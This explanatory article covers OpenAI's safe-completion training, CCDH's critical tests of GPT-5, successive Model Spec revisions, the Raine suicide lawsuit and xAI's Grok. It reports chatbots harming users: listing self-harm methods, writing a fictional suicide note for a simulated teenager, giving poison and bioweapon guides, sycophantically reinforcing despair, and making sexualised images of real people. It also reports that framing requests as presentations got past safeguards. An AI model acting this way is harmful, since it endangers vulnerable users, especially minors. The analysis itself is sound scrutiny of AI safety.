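OpenAI changed its written policy on illicit behaviour along with the training. Under the old policy, the model refused requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, and requests that too closely resembled them. The test is now whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. A user who asks how car thieves steal cars can now get a broad overview of well-known methods, but not instructions.

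Intent still matters only when a user says they mean to cause harm. If a user says they want to blow up a building, for example, the model should politely decline, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else.

Training starts with a supervised stage. Every safety-related request belongs to a category, such as privacy or erotic content, with its own written rules. The researchers placed those rules before the request and had a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also had the rules, filtered out examples with unsafe answers. The researchers then removed the rules from the request and trained the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, which teaches it to apply the rules without seeing them.

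Deliberative alignment used much the same procedure, but it told the model to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training offers three choices:

- **Direct answer:** a full reply to a harmless request.
- **Safe completion:** general guidance without operational detail, for content that the policy restricts but does not ban.
- **Refusal with redirection:** a polite refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives, for a request the model cannot safely meet even in part.

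Refusals therefore remain in the training data. In one example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out of the shop with earbuds in their bag. The sample reply declines to help, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. The new training discourages refusals that give no reason and offer nothing else.

The reply OpenAI uses to advertise the method is also largely a refusal. GPT-5 declined to give any figures in response to the fireworks question. It referred the user to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified equipment, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. o3 had answered the same question in full.

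### A reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety

In the reinforcement learning stage, two scoring models grade each of the model's replies. Yuan and colleagues define the reward for reply i as:

r_i = h_i · s_i

Here s_i is the safety score and h_i is the helpfulness score, both of which run from 0 to 1. A reply that fully follows the policy gets a safety score of 1, one with a severe or definite violation gets 0, and one with a minor or borderline violation falls in between. A reply can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving clear reasons for declining and useful alternatives. Both scoring models grade the final reply in light of the request, not the model's reasoning.

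Suppose a user asks how people open a bicycle lock without the key. The user may have lost the key, or may want to steal a bicycle. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h · s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for defeating common locks | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| General account of why some locks are weak, plus advice on proving ownership to a locksmith | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
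| One-sentence refusal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The general account is clearly the best reply under safe-completion training. Refusal training would have favored the instructions if the model was supposed to classify the question as harmless, and the refusal otherwise.

The formula also gives bare refusals a low reward. In the example, the refusal earns 0.05, less than the instructions earn, even though the instructions partly break the rules. A severe violation would earn 0, only slightly less than the refusal. A model trained this way has a strong incentive to write something useful.

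Yuan's team says the aim is to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores does not quite enforce strict compliance. If the safety score of the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.80, their reward would be 0.76, higher than the fully safe account's 0.70. They would earn more than the safe account at any safety score above about 0.74 (0.70 ÷ 0.95). Training can therefore favour a reply that departs slightly from the policy if it is helpful enough, depending on how harshly the safety scorer marks borderline replies.

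### OpenAI's comparisons by type of intent

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The first was a controlled pair, built with a set-up similar to that of its o4-mini model. Both models had the same architecture and otherwise the same training data, but one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The second pair was two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. These also differ in design, data and general ability, so GPT-5's results cannot be attributed to safe completions alone.

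The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT conversations, with the users' identities removed. Each model answered every request four times. A reasoning model then classified the user's intent from the request alone, checked each reply against OpenAI's policy, and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. The helpfulness averages include only replies it judged safe.

The table shows how results changed from refusal training to safe-completion training, with the size of the change where Yuan and colleagues state it.

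| User's apparent intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking: safety | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | About the same | Small gain | Gain | Gain |
| Dual-use | Gain | Small gain | Gain of 9 percentage points | Gain |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | Gain of 10 percentage points | Large gain |

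The controlled pair is the better guide to what the training method does. It supports OpenAI's main claim, that judging the reply improves safety on dual-use questions. It gives less support to the idea that the method makes a model safer against openly malicious requests. GPT-5 Thinking's 10-point gain on those requests may have come mostly from its other improvements. In the largest category, illicit behaviour, the controlled pair's safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests than its refusal-trained model. Yuan's team thinks the extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates small violations.

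The gain in helpfulness on malicious requests could come from more constructive refusals, without any increase in help with doing harm. The grader gives a bare refusal a score of 1, a reply that offers only safety information a 2, and one that offers suitable alternatives a 3. Training also rewarded such constructive replies directly, so the test partly measures how well the model learned to produce them.

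A developer might get some of this benefit with the method proposed in *ALTSTEER* (2026), which steers the wording of replies towards explanations and alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How serious the remaining errors were

OpenAI also had a reasoning model rate the harmfulness of each unsafe reply as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. This grader did not have OpenAI's policy, so its ratings did not depend directly on the company's rules.

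In both pairs, the unsafe replies were less harmful after safe-completion training. On malicious requests, the clearest change was a drop in highly harmful replies and a rise in those with low harm. On harmless and dual-use requests, unsafe replies shifted mainly from moderate to low or negligible harm.

A separate biology test used 620 requests, most of which could have led to dangerous answers and some of which only looked dangerous. In the controlled pair, safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies, 3.7% were highly harmful and 11.0% moderately harmful, for a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies overall, so the number of moderately or highly harmful replies fell proportionally more than their share did.

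### What human reviewers thought

OpenAI then checked the automatic grading against human reviews. For each of 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the two models' replies without knowing which model had written which. They did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment of what was safe.

| Human ratings | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
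|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which this model was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The share of replies with the worst safety rating fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

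This is useful evidence because the reviewers found the new models slightly safer even without a policy to follow. However, safety improved much less than helpfulness. OpenAI also recruited the reviewers and chose the requests, and the reviewers judged only one of the four subjects in the main test.

### How measured safety and sensitive content can rise together

A safety rate of this kind measures the share of replies that do not break the company's rules, not how often the model writes about sensitive subjects. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 requests about a sensitive subject, and a stricter outside reviewer also objects to one in five of the substantive replies that the company's rules allow.

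| Invented figures | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with nothing about the subject | 600 | 100 |
| Replies with some content about the subject | 400 | 900 |
| Of these, replies that break the company's rules | 100 | 50 |
| Of these, other replies the stricter reviewer considers harmful | 60 | 170 |
| Harmful by the company's rules | 10% | 5% |
| Harmful according to the stricter reviewer | 16% | 22% |

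Because the new model writes about the subject in 900 replies instead of 400, harmful replies would become more common even if the share of those replies that were unsafe fell by half. The company would accurately report the lower rate, while the outside reviewer would accurately report the higher total.

The difference matters most when a general answer can do harm. Somebody who wants to build a weapon needs precise details, so a reply that leaves them out is much less dangerous. But a list of extreme diets may be enough to harm a teenager with an eating disorder, even if each diet comes with a warning.

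### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's test

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, claimed that, contrary to OpenAI's conclusion, safe completions prevented unsafe replies less effectively than refusals had. Its report, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. CCDH urged European regulators to intervene. It announced its findings on 14 October 2025, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025).

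CCDH's researchers sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that they judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). They also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 often included warnings, but placed them right beside the risky content, and CCDH dismissed them as a token gesture.

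Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* describes some differences between the two models. When the researchers asked for common methods of self-harm, GPT-4o told the user to seek help, whereas GPT-5 listed six. GPT-5 also wrote a fictional suicide note, which GPT-4o refused to do.

The overall gap of 11 replies is not strong evidence that GPT-5 was worse. If the two models were equally likely to give harmful replies, and the replies were independent, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about 15% of tests of this size. CCDH's results for the older model also vary. Commbox's *Fake friend* summarises an earlier CCDH test of ChatGPT, when it ran on GPT-4o, in which 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful. CCDH later found the same rate for GPT-5. The earlier test sent each prompt several times, so the figures are not directly comparable,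 but they show how much the rate depends on the prompts and the scoring.

The difference in follow-up suggestions is too large to be due to chance, but the suggestions are not always harmful. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* reproduces parts of four GPT-5 replies from September 2025, and all four end by offering more help. The offers include a chart of the health risks of extreme diets and a safer weight-loss plan. Safe-completion training may have encouraged such offers, since it rewards constructive alternatives, but OpenAI could also have introduced them through other training.

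### Why the two sets of results differ

OpenAI divided its 9,000 test requests into four categories: illicit behaviour (67%), hate (14%), sensitive information (10%) and erotic content (9%). OpenAI's definitions of these categories do not include suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, which made up most of the CCDH test. The safe-completion paper therefore offers no direct evidence on the subjects where CCDH found the worst replies.

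OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, while CCDH compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 could be safer than o3 but less safe than GPT-4o, particularly if GPT-4o refused more readily. Because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways, CCDH could not show that safe completions caused the change. Only OpenAI's controlled pair of models isolates the effect of the training method.

OpenAI and CCDH used different definitions of harm. OpenAI's main grader checked for violations of the company's policy. In its September test, CCDH classed a reply as harmful if it contained any information that could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, or if it presented these as positive or normal. By that standard, a reply can be harmful even if it discourages the behaviour.

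In one September reply, GPT-5 declined to write a realistic goodbye note and then wrote a fictional one for a presentation. In another, it described a very low-calorie five-day diet and warned that the diet was unsafe. Both look like attempts at a safe completion, since they provide some of the requested content with a fictional setting or a warning as a safeguard. The account belonged to a simulated 13-year-old girl. A teacher preparing a lesson might find these replies useful, but a girl of that age could ignore the safeguards and use the note or the diet.

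### OpenAI's answer and its October update

OpenAI objected that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through the API, which outside developers use to build the model into their products. The company told *The Guardian* that the ChatGPT interface has additional protections. It also said that the study did not reflect improvements from early October, including a GPT-5 model better at recognising distress, automatic switching to safer models, and parental controls.

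The objection about the API is reasonable in principle. In its audit of chatbot safety, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) treats the API and the public chat window as separate systems because only the chat window has all of the company's added safeguards. A result from the API is therefore better evidence of how the model was trained than of what ChatGPT users see.

It does not refute CCDH's findings, however. The September replies came from an ordinary ChatGPT account that the researchers had registered to the simulated girl in Dublin. They held two conversations and sometimes added that the request was for a presentation, which made the model more likely to comply. They then reported the 20 most harmful replies to OpenAI. Because they picked the worst replies, the exercise gives no failure rate, but it shows that ChatGPT's extra protections did not stop this kind of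 content at the time.

In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the document in which it reports safety tests, OpenAI compared the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with the update of 3 October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and it says the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

The same addendum reports how often each version avoided breaking OpenAI's policy. These are some of the results outside mental health.

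| Subject | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Exploitative sexual content | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% | 95.9% |
| Personal data | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

Language models graded the tests. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The figures still show that, after safe-completion training, the August version handled many difficult cases badly that further work could fix. They do not show how refusal training would have performed, because both versions were GPT-5 models.

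### Later evidence from teenagers' accounts and biology questions

CCDH published another report on ChatGPT, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026, this time testing the safeguards that OpenAI had promised for children. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the researchers judged 41% of replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when they used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child seemed to be in crisis. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) adds that parental alerts varied across the four countries tested.

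OpenAI's earlier objection about the API doesn't apply to these results, because the researchers used accounts set up for teenagers. But the reported figures include no refusal-trained model for comparison, so they don't show whether safe completions made the replies better or worse. The jump from 41% to 82% does show that the way a user presents a request still has a large effect, even though judging the reply was supposed to reduce it.

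Some evidence on biology, the subject of OpenAI's most detailed severity figures, also comes from real users. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from July 2026. After the summer of 2025, hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons, and some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a secondary-school biology student could follow. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

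OpenAI's systems blocked most of these requests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, and the company suspended the accounts involved. The reports do not show whether the guides reached users because of safe-completion training, a failure of the outside filters, or both. They also do not establish that the guides would have worked, or that they contained anything a user could not find elsewhere. But safe-completion training should penalise replies such as a detailed guide to making a poison most heavily, however the user words the request.

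## Changes to ChatGPT's written rules on sex, self-harm and violence

When OpenAI reports that a reply was safe, it usually means that the reply followed the company's written policy, which OpenAI keeps changing. The public version is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI has revised it several times since the first draft of 8 May 2024, and the dated versions show which subjects it wanted ChatGPT to refuse at each point. It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT actually refused them, a question that reached a court in August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

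### From a written rule to a trained reply

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the Model Spec as a first draft of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec covers only the model, not monitoring, account bans or other parts of the product, so ChatGPT can become stricter or looser without any change to the text.

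OpenAI deliberately leaves its training recipe out of the Model Spec, because the recipe may change while the intended behaviour stays the same, but a few details are public. Parts of the 2024 draft came from internal documents that OpenAI already used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgments of replies supply the reward, according to Data Phoenix's *The Model Spec outlines OpenAI's approach to desired model behavior*. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* quotes a passage in which OpenAI also planned to explore how far its models could learn directly from the document. The fullest account of how written rules are turned into grades is still the one for safe-completion training, in which scoring models grade replies against the policy.

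One example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a request for a steamy story about two people on a train. In the version of 12 February 2025, a one-line refusal and a non-explicit story are both acceptable, while an explicit story breaks the rule. By 27 October 2025, OpenAI had removed the one-line refusal, and the acceptable reply declined the explicit part and then told the story. OpenAI does not state that graders follow the Spec's examples, but if they do, a model that simply refused would have scored well in February and less well in October.

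OpenAI usually aims for its written rules to describe how the model will behave zero to three months later, so the rules should be slightly ahead of the model. It says the model may also depart from the rules because training lags behind a revision, teaches something unintended or doesn't cover a situation that a user brings. OpenAI adds that a model may give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new cases.

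OpenAI sometimes seems to have changed the Spec after it changed the model. OpenAI released GPT-5, with its safe-completion training, in August 2025. In the February version of the Spec, some categories of harmful request call for "refusal or extra caution", and in the October version they call for "refusal or safe completion". OpenAI made that edit after releasing GPT-5, unless it had done so before then in an intermediate version, such as the one dated 11 April 2025.

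Changing the rules also makes progress harder to measure. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system of May 2024 had. It credited most of the gain to training but said that changes in the rules might explain some of it. If a company permits something its model was already doing, the model's score goes up even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

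### The changes in order

The entries for October 2025 give the changes since February, some of which OpenAI may have made in the versions between.

| Date | Subject | What OpenAI wrote or announced | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Self-harm | Refuse | Starting point |
| May 2024 | Self-harm | Listen, offer crisis resources, stay in the conversation | Looser |
| May 2024 | Sex | Avoid anything unsuitable for a professional setting | Starting point |
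| February 2025 | Sex | Avoid erotica, except in creative and some other contexts | Looser |
| February 2025 | Self-harm | Stay in the conversation, never encourage or enable self-harm | Disputed |
| October 2025 | Sex | Same ban, but OpenAI can lift it for chosen products or users | Looser |
| October 2025 | Violence | Decline dangerous requests and offer a safe alternative | Looser in form |
| October 2025 | Self-harm | Respond to indirect signs of danger too | Stricter |
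| December 2025 | Teenagers | Avoid romantic, sexual and violent role-play | Stricter |
| October 2026 | Violence | Give less detail on weapons and attacks, end some chats | Stricter |

### Sexual content

OpenAI's first draft ruled out anything that would not be "appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting", which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity (Virtualization Review, 2024). This test is broad enough to exclude plenty of published fiction.

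The February 2025 revision dropped the office standard. OpenAI now ruled out erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual acts, and extreme gore, with exceptions for scientific, historical, news, creative "or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". It moved slurs to a separate rule on hateful content and made avoiding swearing a guideline. It also tightened the rule on material that users supplied. In the first draft, OpenAI had told the assistant never to refuse to transform or analyse such material. It now asked the assistant to comply with "limited requests" of this kind, without adding anything disallowed.

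OpenAI presented the revision as a defence of intellectual freedom, and wrote that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model is not causing significant harm. It also intended the section on limits to cover every reason its models should have to refuse. A refusal on any other ground would then count as a mistake, which gives the model's trainers a reason to train such refusals out.

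In a comment in the same version, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. It promised to keep a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that adults should have as much freedom as possible without harming others, and that chatbots for teenagers should not flirt, according to TRT Haber's *ChatGPT, ebeveyn denetimlerini devreye aldı*. OpenAI announced its plan for adult content the following month.

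The Spec of 27 October did not put that plan into effect. Erotica remained off by default, and the comment still described OpenAI as exploring the idea. OpenAI had replaced "creative" with "artistic" in the list of exceptions, which if anything sounds narrower. The more important edit changed the rule's level of authority. In February the rule had been at the platform level, along with the rules on self-harm, hate and dangerous information. By October OpenAI had split that level in two, moving those other rules to the root level, which is fixed, and the erotica rule to the system level, where OpenAI can vary rules by product or by a user's age.

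OpenAI could therefore allow erotica for adults without changing the Spec again. This is evidence that OpenAI was preparing a launch, but it does not show that ChatGPT wrote erotica. The ban on sexual content involving minors stayed at the root level, and OpenAI calls such material the only content its models may never produce.

The safety tests that OpenAI published for GPT-5 that month don't show whether ChatGPT had become more willing to write permitted mature fiction. They counted violations, so a model that refused every love scene would have passed. Compliance with the policy on exploitative sexual content did rise between August and October, so OpenAI was enforcing that policy more strictly while it prepared to loosen its rules on other sexual content.

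### Self-harm

The oldest known rule dates from July 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. TIME quotes OpenAI's guidelines as telling the model to "Provide a refusal such as 'I can't answer that'" and describes this as an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm outright. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* describes it more narrowly, as a rule against prompts that promote, encourage or depict self-harm. If the narrower description is right, the 2022 rule did not clearly cover someone who wrote that they felt hopeless, and the later rules partly filled that gap.

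In its May 2024 draft, OpenAI asked the assistant to give users a space to feel heard and understood, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources where applicable. It added that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI changed "should not" to "should never" and listed as a violation a reply in which the chatbot says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject.

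There is a reasonable case for a rule that keeps the conversation going, because a person who confides in a chatbot and gets a stock refusal may feel rejected and may not look for help elsewhere. But the rule relies on the model to handle every later message well. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert, warns that AI lacks the nuanced understanding to recognise psychological distress and respond appropriately, according to eWeek. The chatbot also could not alert anyone if a user was in immediate danger.

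By October 2025 OpenAI had widened the rule on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, as well as users who never mention suicide but whose messages strongly suggest a risk. In one new example, a user who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item. Answering this question, which looks harmless on its own, is now a violation, and the model should instead express concern and point the user to help. The change will probably produce some mistaken refusals, since some users in this situation will want the item for ordinary reasons, but here a mistaken refusal does little harm compared with a mistaken answer.

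### The Raine case as a test of cause

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint* (2025). He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his suicide coach. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company.

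The original complaint put much of the blame on a rushed release. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family alleges that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible. On 22 October they added an allegation that OpenAI weakened its self-harm protocols two months before the death, through the February revision of the Spec (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says*, 2025). Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

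The Spec supports part of this account. OpenAI moved from a sample refusal in 2022 to a 2024 rule against leaving the conversation, which it made more emphatic in February 2025. It also placed self-harm under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations", separate from the section on disallowed content.

Despite the milder heading, the February version contained a ban that neither users nor developers could override: the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the example reply to a user who asks about ways to die, the assistant declines, expresses sympathy and gives a crisis line. The first draft's list of rules, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reproduced it, has no entry for self-harm, so in that respect the subject became more prominent in February. The change from 2022 to 2024 is much better evidence of loosening than the change in February 2025.

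The dates weaken the link further. SiliconANGLE reported on 8 May 2024 that OpenAI had yet to implement the Spec in its current form, and GPT-4o came out that same month. The published draft can hardly have shaped the original GPT-4o, although the internal guidelines behind it may have. The February revision came five months after Adam began using ChatGPT, so it cannot explain any earlier reply. It could have affected replies in February, March or April only if OpenAI retrained the model or changed its system prompt within weeks. That is possible, but OpenAI estimates that its models can lag the document by up to three months, which is longer than the time between the revision and the last of those replies.

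The reported conversations also broke both versions of OpenAI's rules. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. ChatGPT's count is hard to interpret because it would include any message that urged him to get help. The May 2024 rule called for crisis resources when applicable, and the February rule required the assistant always to advise immediate help for a user in imminent danger. ChatGPT's frequent failure to offer help therefore points to a problem in training or in the product at least as much as to permissive rules.

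OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune, so the company could evidently detect the subject. The family argues that it could also have stopped the conversations and sent Adam to safety resources. The Spec doesn't cover monitoring, so this part of the case doesn't depend on OpenAI's revisions to the document.

OpenAI responded publicly on the day the family sued, writing that GPT-5 was significantly better than GPT-4o at avoiding emotional reliance and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with and flattering users. It promised stronger safeguards in long conversations and easier access to help. These remarks suggest other explanations for the replies. A model that tends to agree with its user may reinforce his despair whatever the rule on self-harm, and safeguards that work in a short exchange may fail after months of messages.

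The family's lawyers have asked for a jury trial. According to TIME, they will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. In a similar suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. Letting claims proceed does not establish that a chatbot caused a death, let alone that a particular rule caused a particular reply.

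OpenAI's own records would provide better evidence. Training records could show which version of the self-harm policy the graders used for each release of GPT-4o, and logs could show which release, system prompt and filters were active when Adam wrote. Internal messages might show why OpenAI changed the rule, which would help in assessing Edelson's claim about engagement but not whether the change had any effect.

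The most direct test would be to replay the conversations through two copies of the model that differ only in the self-harm rule used to train them, like the controlled pair in OpenAI's safe-completion study. Suppose, hypothetically, that the copy trained under the old rule gives 20 unsafe replies to 1,000 prompts and the other copy gives 50. Then about 30 of the 50, or 60%, would probably not have occurred under the old rule. The test would show only how likely it is that the rule change caused any single reply, and a court would still have to decide whether the replies contributed to the death.

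### Stricter rules for teenagers

The family wanted OpenAI to verify every ChatGPT user's age, require parental consent and controls for minors, and automatically end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. According to TRT Haber, the controls limited graphic content, romantic and sexual role-play, dangerous viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals on teenagers' accounts, and would alert parents if a teenager showed signs of intending self-harm.

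OpenAI then published written rules for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, on 18 December 2025. Its models should avoid immersive romantic role-play with teenagers, and any sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't graphic, according to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*. They should take extra care with body image and eating, and should not help a teenager hide risky behaviour from caregivers. They should put safety ahead of a teenager's freedom when the two conflict.

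These limits apply even when a user presents a request as fictional, historical or educational. Earlier in 2025, CCDH's researchers had got harmful replies on a simulated 13-year-old's account, partly by saying that a request was for a presentation, a weakness that the new rule addresses. Yet in CCDH's report of November 2026, simple tricks still doubled the share of replies to simulated children that it judged harmful. CCDH does not measure breaches of the Spec, but its results suggest that the rule did not reliably fix the weakness.

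Critics had warned, Fox News reports, that examples in a policy document do not prove that a model behaves consistently. Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec had prohibited excessive agreeableness, but the company's models still mirrored users in harmful ways.

### Weapons and violence

Between February and October 2025, OpenAI made its sample replies about violence less curt. In the February version, the assistant apologises and declines when a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb. In the October version, it declines to give weapons instructions, then offers a general account of how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. When a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS, the assistant refuses in one sentence in the February version. In October it refuses, then offers to explain how such propaganda works and how communities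 can resist it.

OpenAI did not relax the ban on dangerous detail in either case, and it kept outright refusals for some clearly malicious requests. The Spec had adopted the style of GPT-5's safe completions. As with those replies, the approach works only if the part that is given as safe is in fact safe. An outline of how recruitment pamphlets work could help a teacher, but it could also help a recruiter a little.

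But a year later, on 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT tells people about weapons and attacks, as CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them. People can still ask about the effects on victims and communities, and about warning signs and prevention, according to Tabletowo's *Nowe ograniczenie w ChatGPT. OpenAI wreszcie bierze na siebie odpowiedzialność?*.

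OpenAI also restricts the practical information ChatGPT gives teenagers about weapons and security systems, even if the question "appears harmless", as Chen notes in *OpenAI Adds Stricter Limits For Teens Asking About Firearms* (2026). A 16-year-old who hunts with a parent and asks how to store a rifle may get less help than before, because the company has decided that a few dangerous answers to teenagers would be worse than many needless refusals. It had argued the opposite for adults in February 2025, when it promised exploration "without arbitrary restrictions".

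The scheme depends on guessing ages correctly. Since January 2026 OpenAI has estimated users' ages and moved anyone it believes to be under 18 to the teenage version of ChatGPT. It says it has now strengthened the system. If the system misjudges a user's age, an adult will get refusals meant for children, or a teenager will avoid the stricter rules on weapons.

ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if a user appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. If the account belongs to a teenager, OpenAI plans to tell the parents. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's earlier conversations contained warning signs, Tabletowo reports.

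Ending a chat is a clear change of approach. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI still wanted the assistant never to quit a conversation about mental health, the area in which the Raines had asked for automatic endings. The new measure covers violence, but a user who talks obsessively about hurting other people may also be in distress, and OpenAI will have to decide which approach takes priority.

OpenAI says the limits are meant to prevent real-world violence. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, suspects that the company mainly wants to protect itself from legal claims. Both motives could be real. The site links the timing to a report, also from October, by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The report found that the teenage version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

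OpenAI planned to start introducing the new limits within weeks of the announcement. It intends to publish a Community Safeguards Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. To test the limits fairly, OpenAI would need to count the harmless questions ChatGPT refused and the chats it ended by mistake, along with the dangerous ones it stopped.

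## Grok's training on sexual content and the images it produced

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and others, also loosened its chatbot's limits on sexual content in 2025. OpenAI set out its looser rules in dated public documents, but outsiders know about xAI's changes mainly from former employees and documents that reporters obtained. The chatbot, Grok, has a public account on X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022 and xAI now owns. Around New Year 2026, the account posted millions of sexualised images, many of them altered photographs of real people.

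### The change in labelling

The fullest account of the change is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, which Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in The Washington Post in February 2026. It draws on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom spoke anonymously.

xAI has hundreds of people it calls AI tutors, who label Grok's outputs so that the company can improve them. It originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, so that their labels would not teach the chatbot to produce it. In spring 2025, weeks before Musk left his post in the US government, the human data team, which oversees the tutors, received a waiver. It warned them that the job would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". By summer, the advice to skip such material had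 changed.

The table lists the main claims about xAI's practices and the evidence that the Post gives for each.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| xAI first advised staff to skip sexual material | Three unnamed people |
| xAI asked the human data team to sign a waiver about disturbing content | Document, which two former employees confirmed receiving |
| xAI told the team to ask job applicants if they would be comfortable with explicit material | Internal note, with no source given for it |
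| The advice to skip sexual material had changed by summer 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone | Estimate by one unnamed worker |
| The audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations | One unnamed worker |
| Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds" | Two unnamed people |
| The AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |
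| X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers about sexual images of children and celebrities | Two unnamed people |
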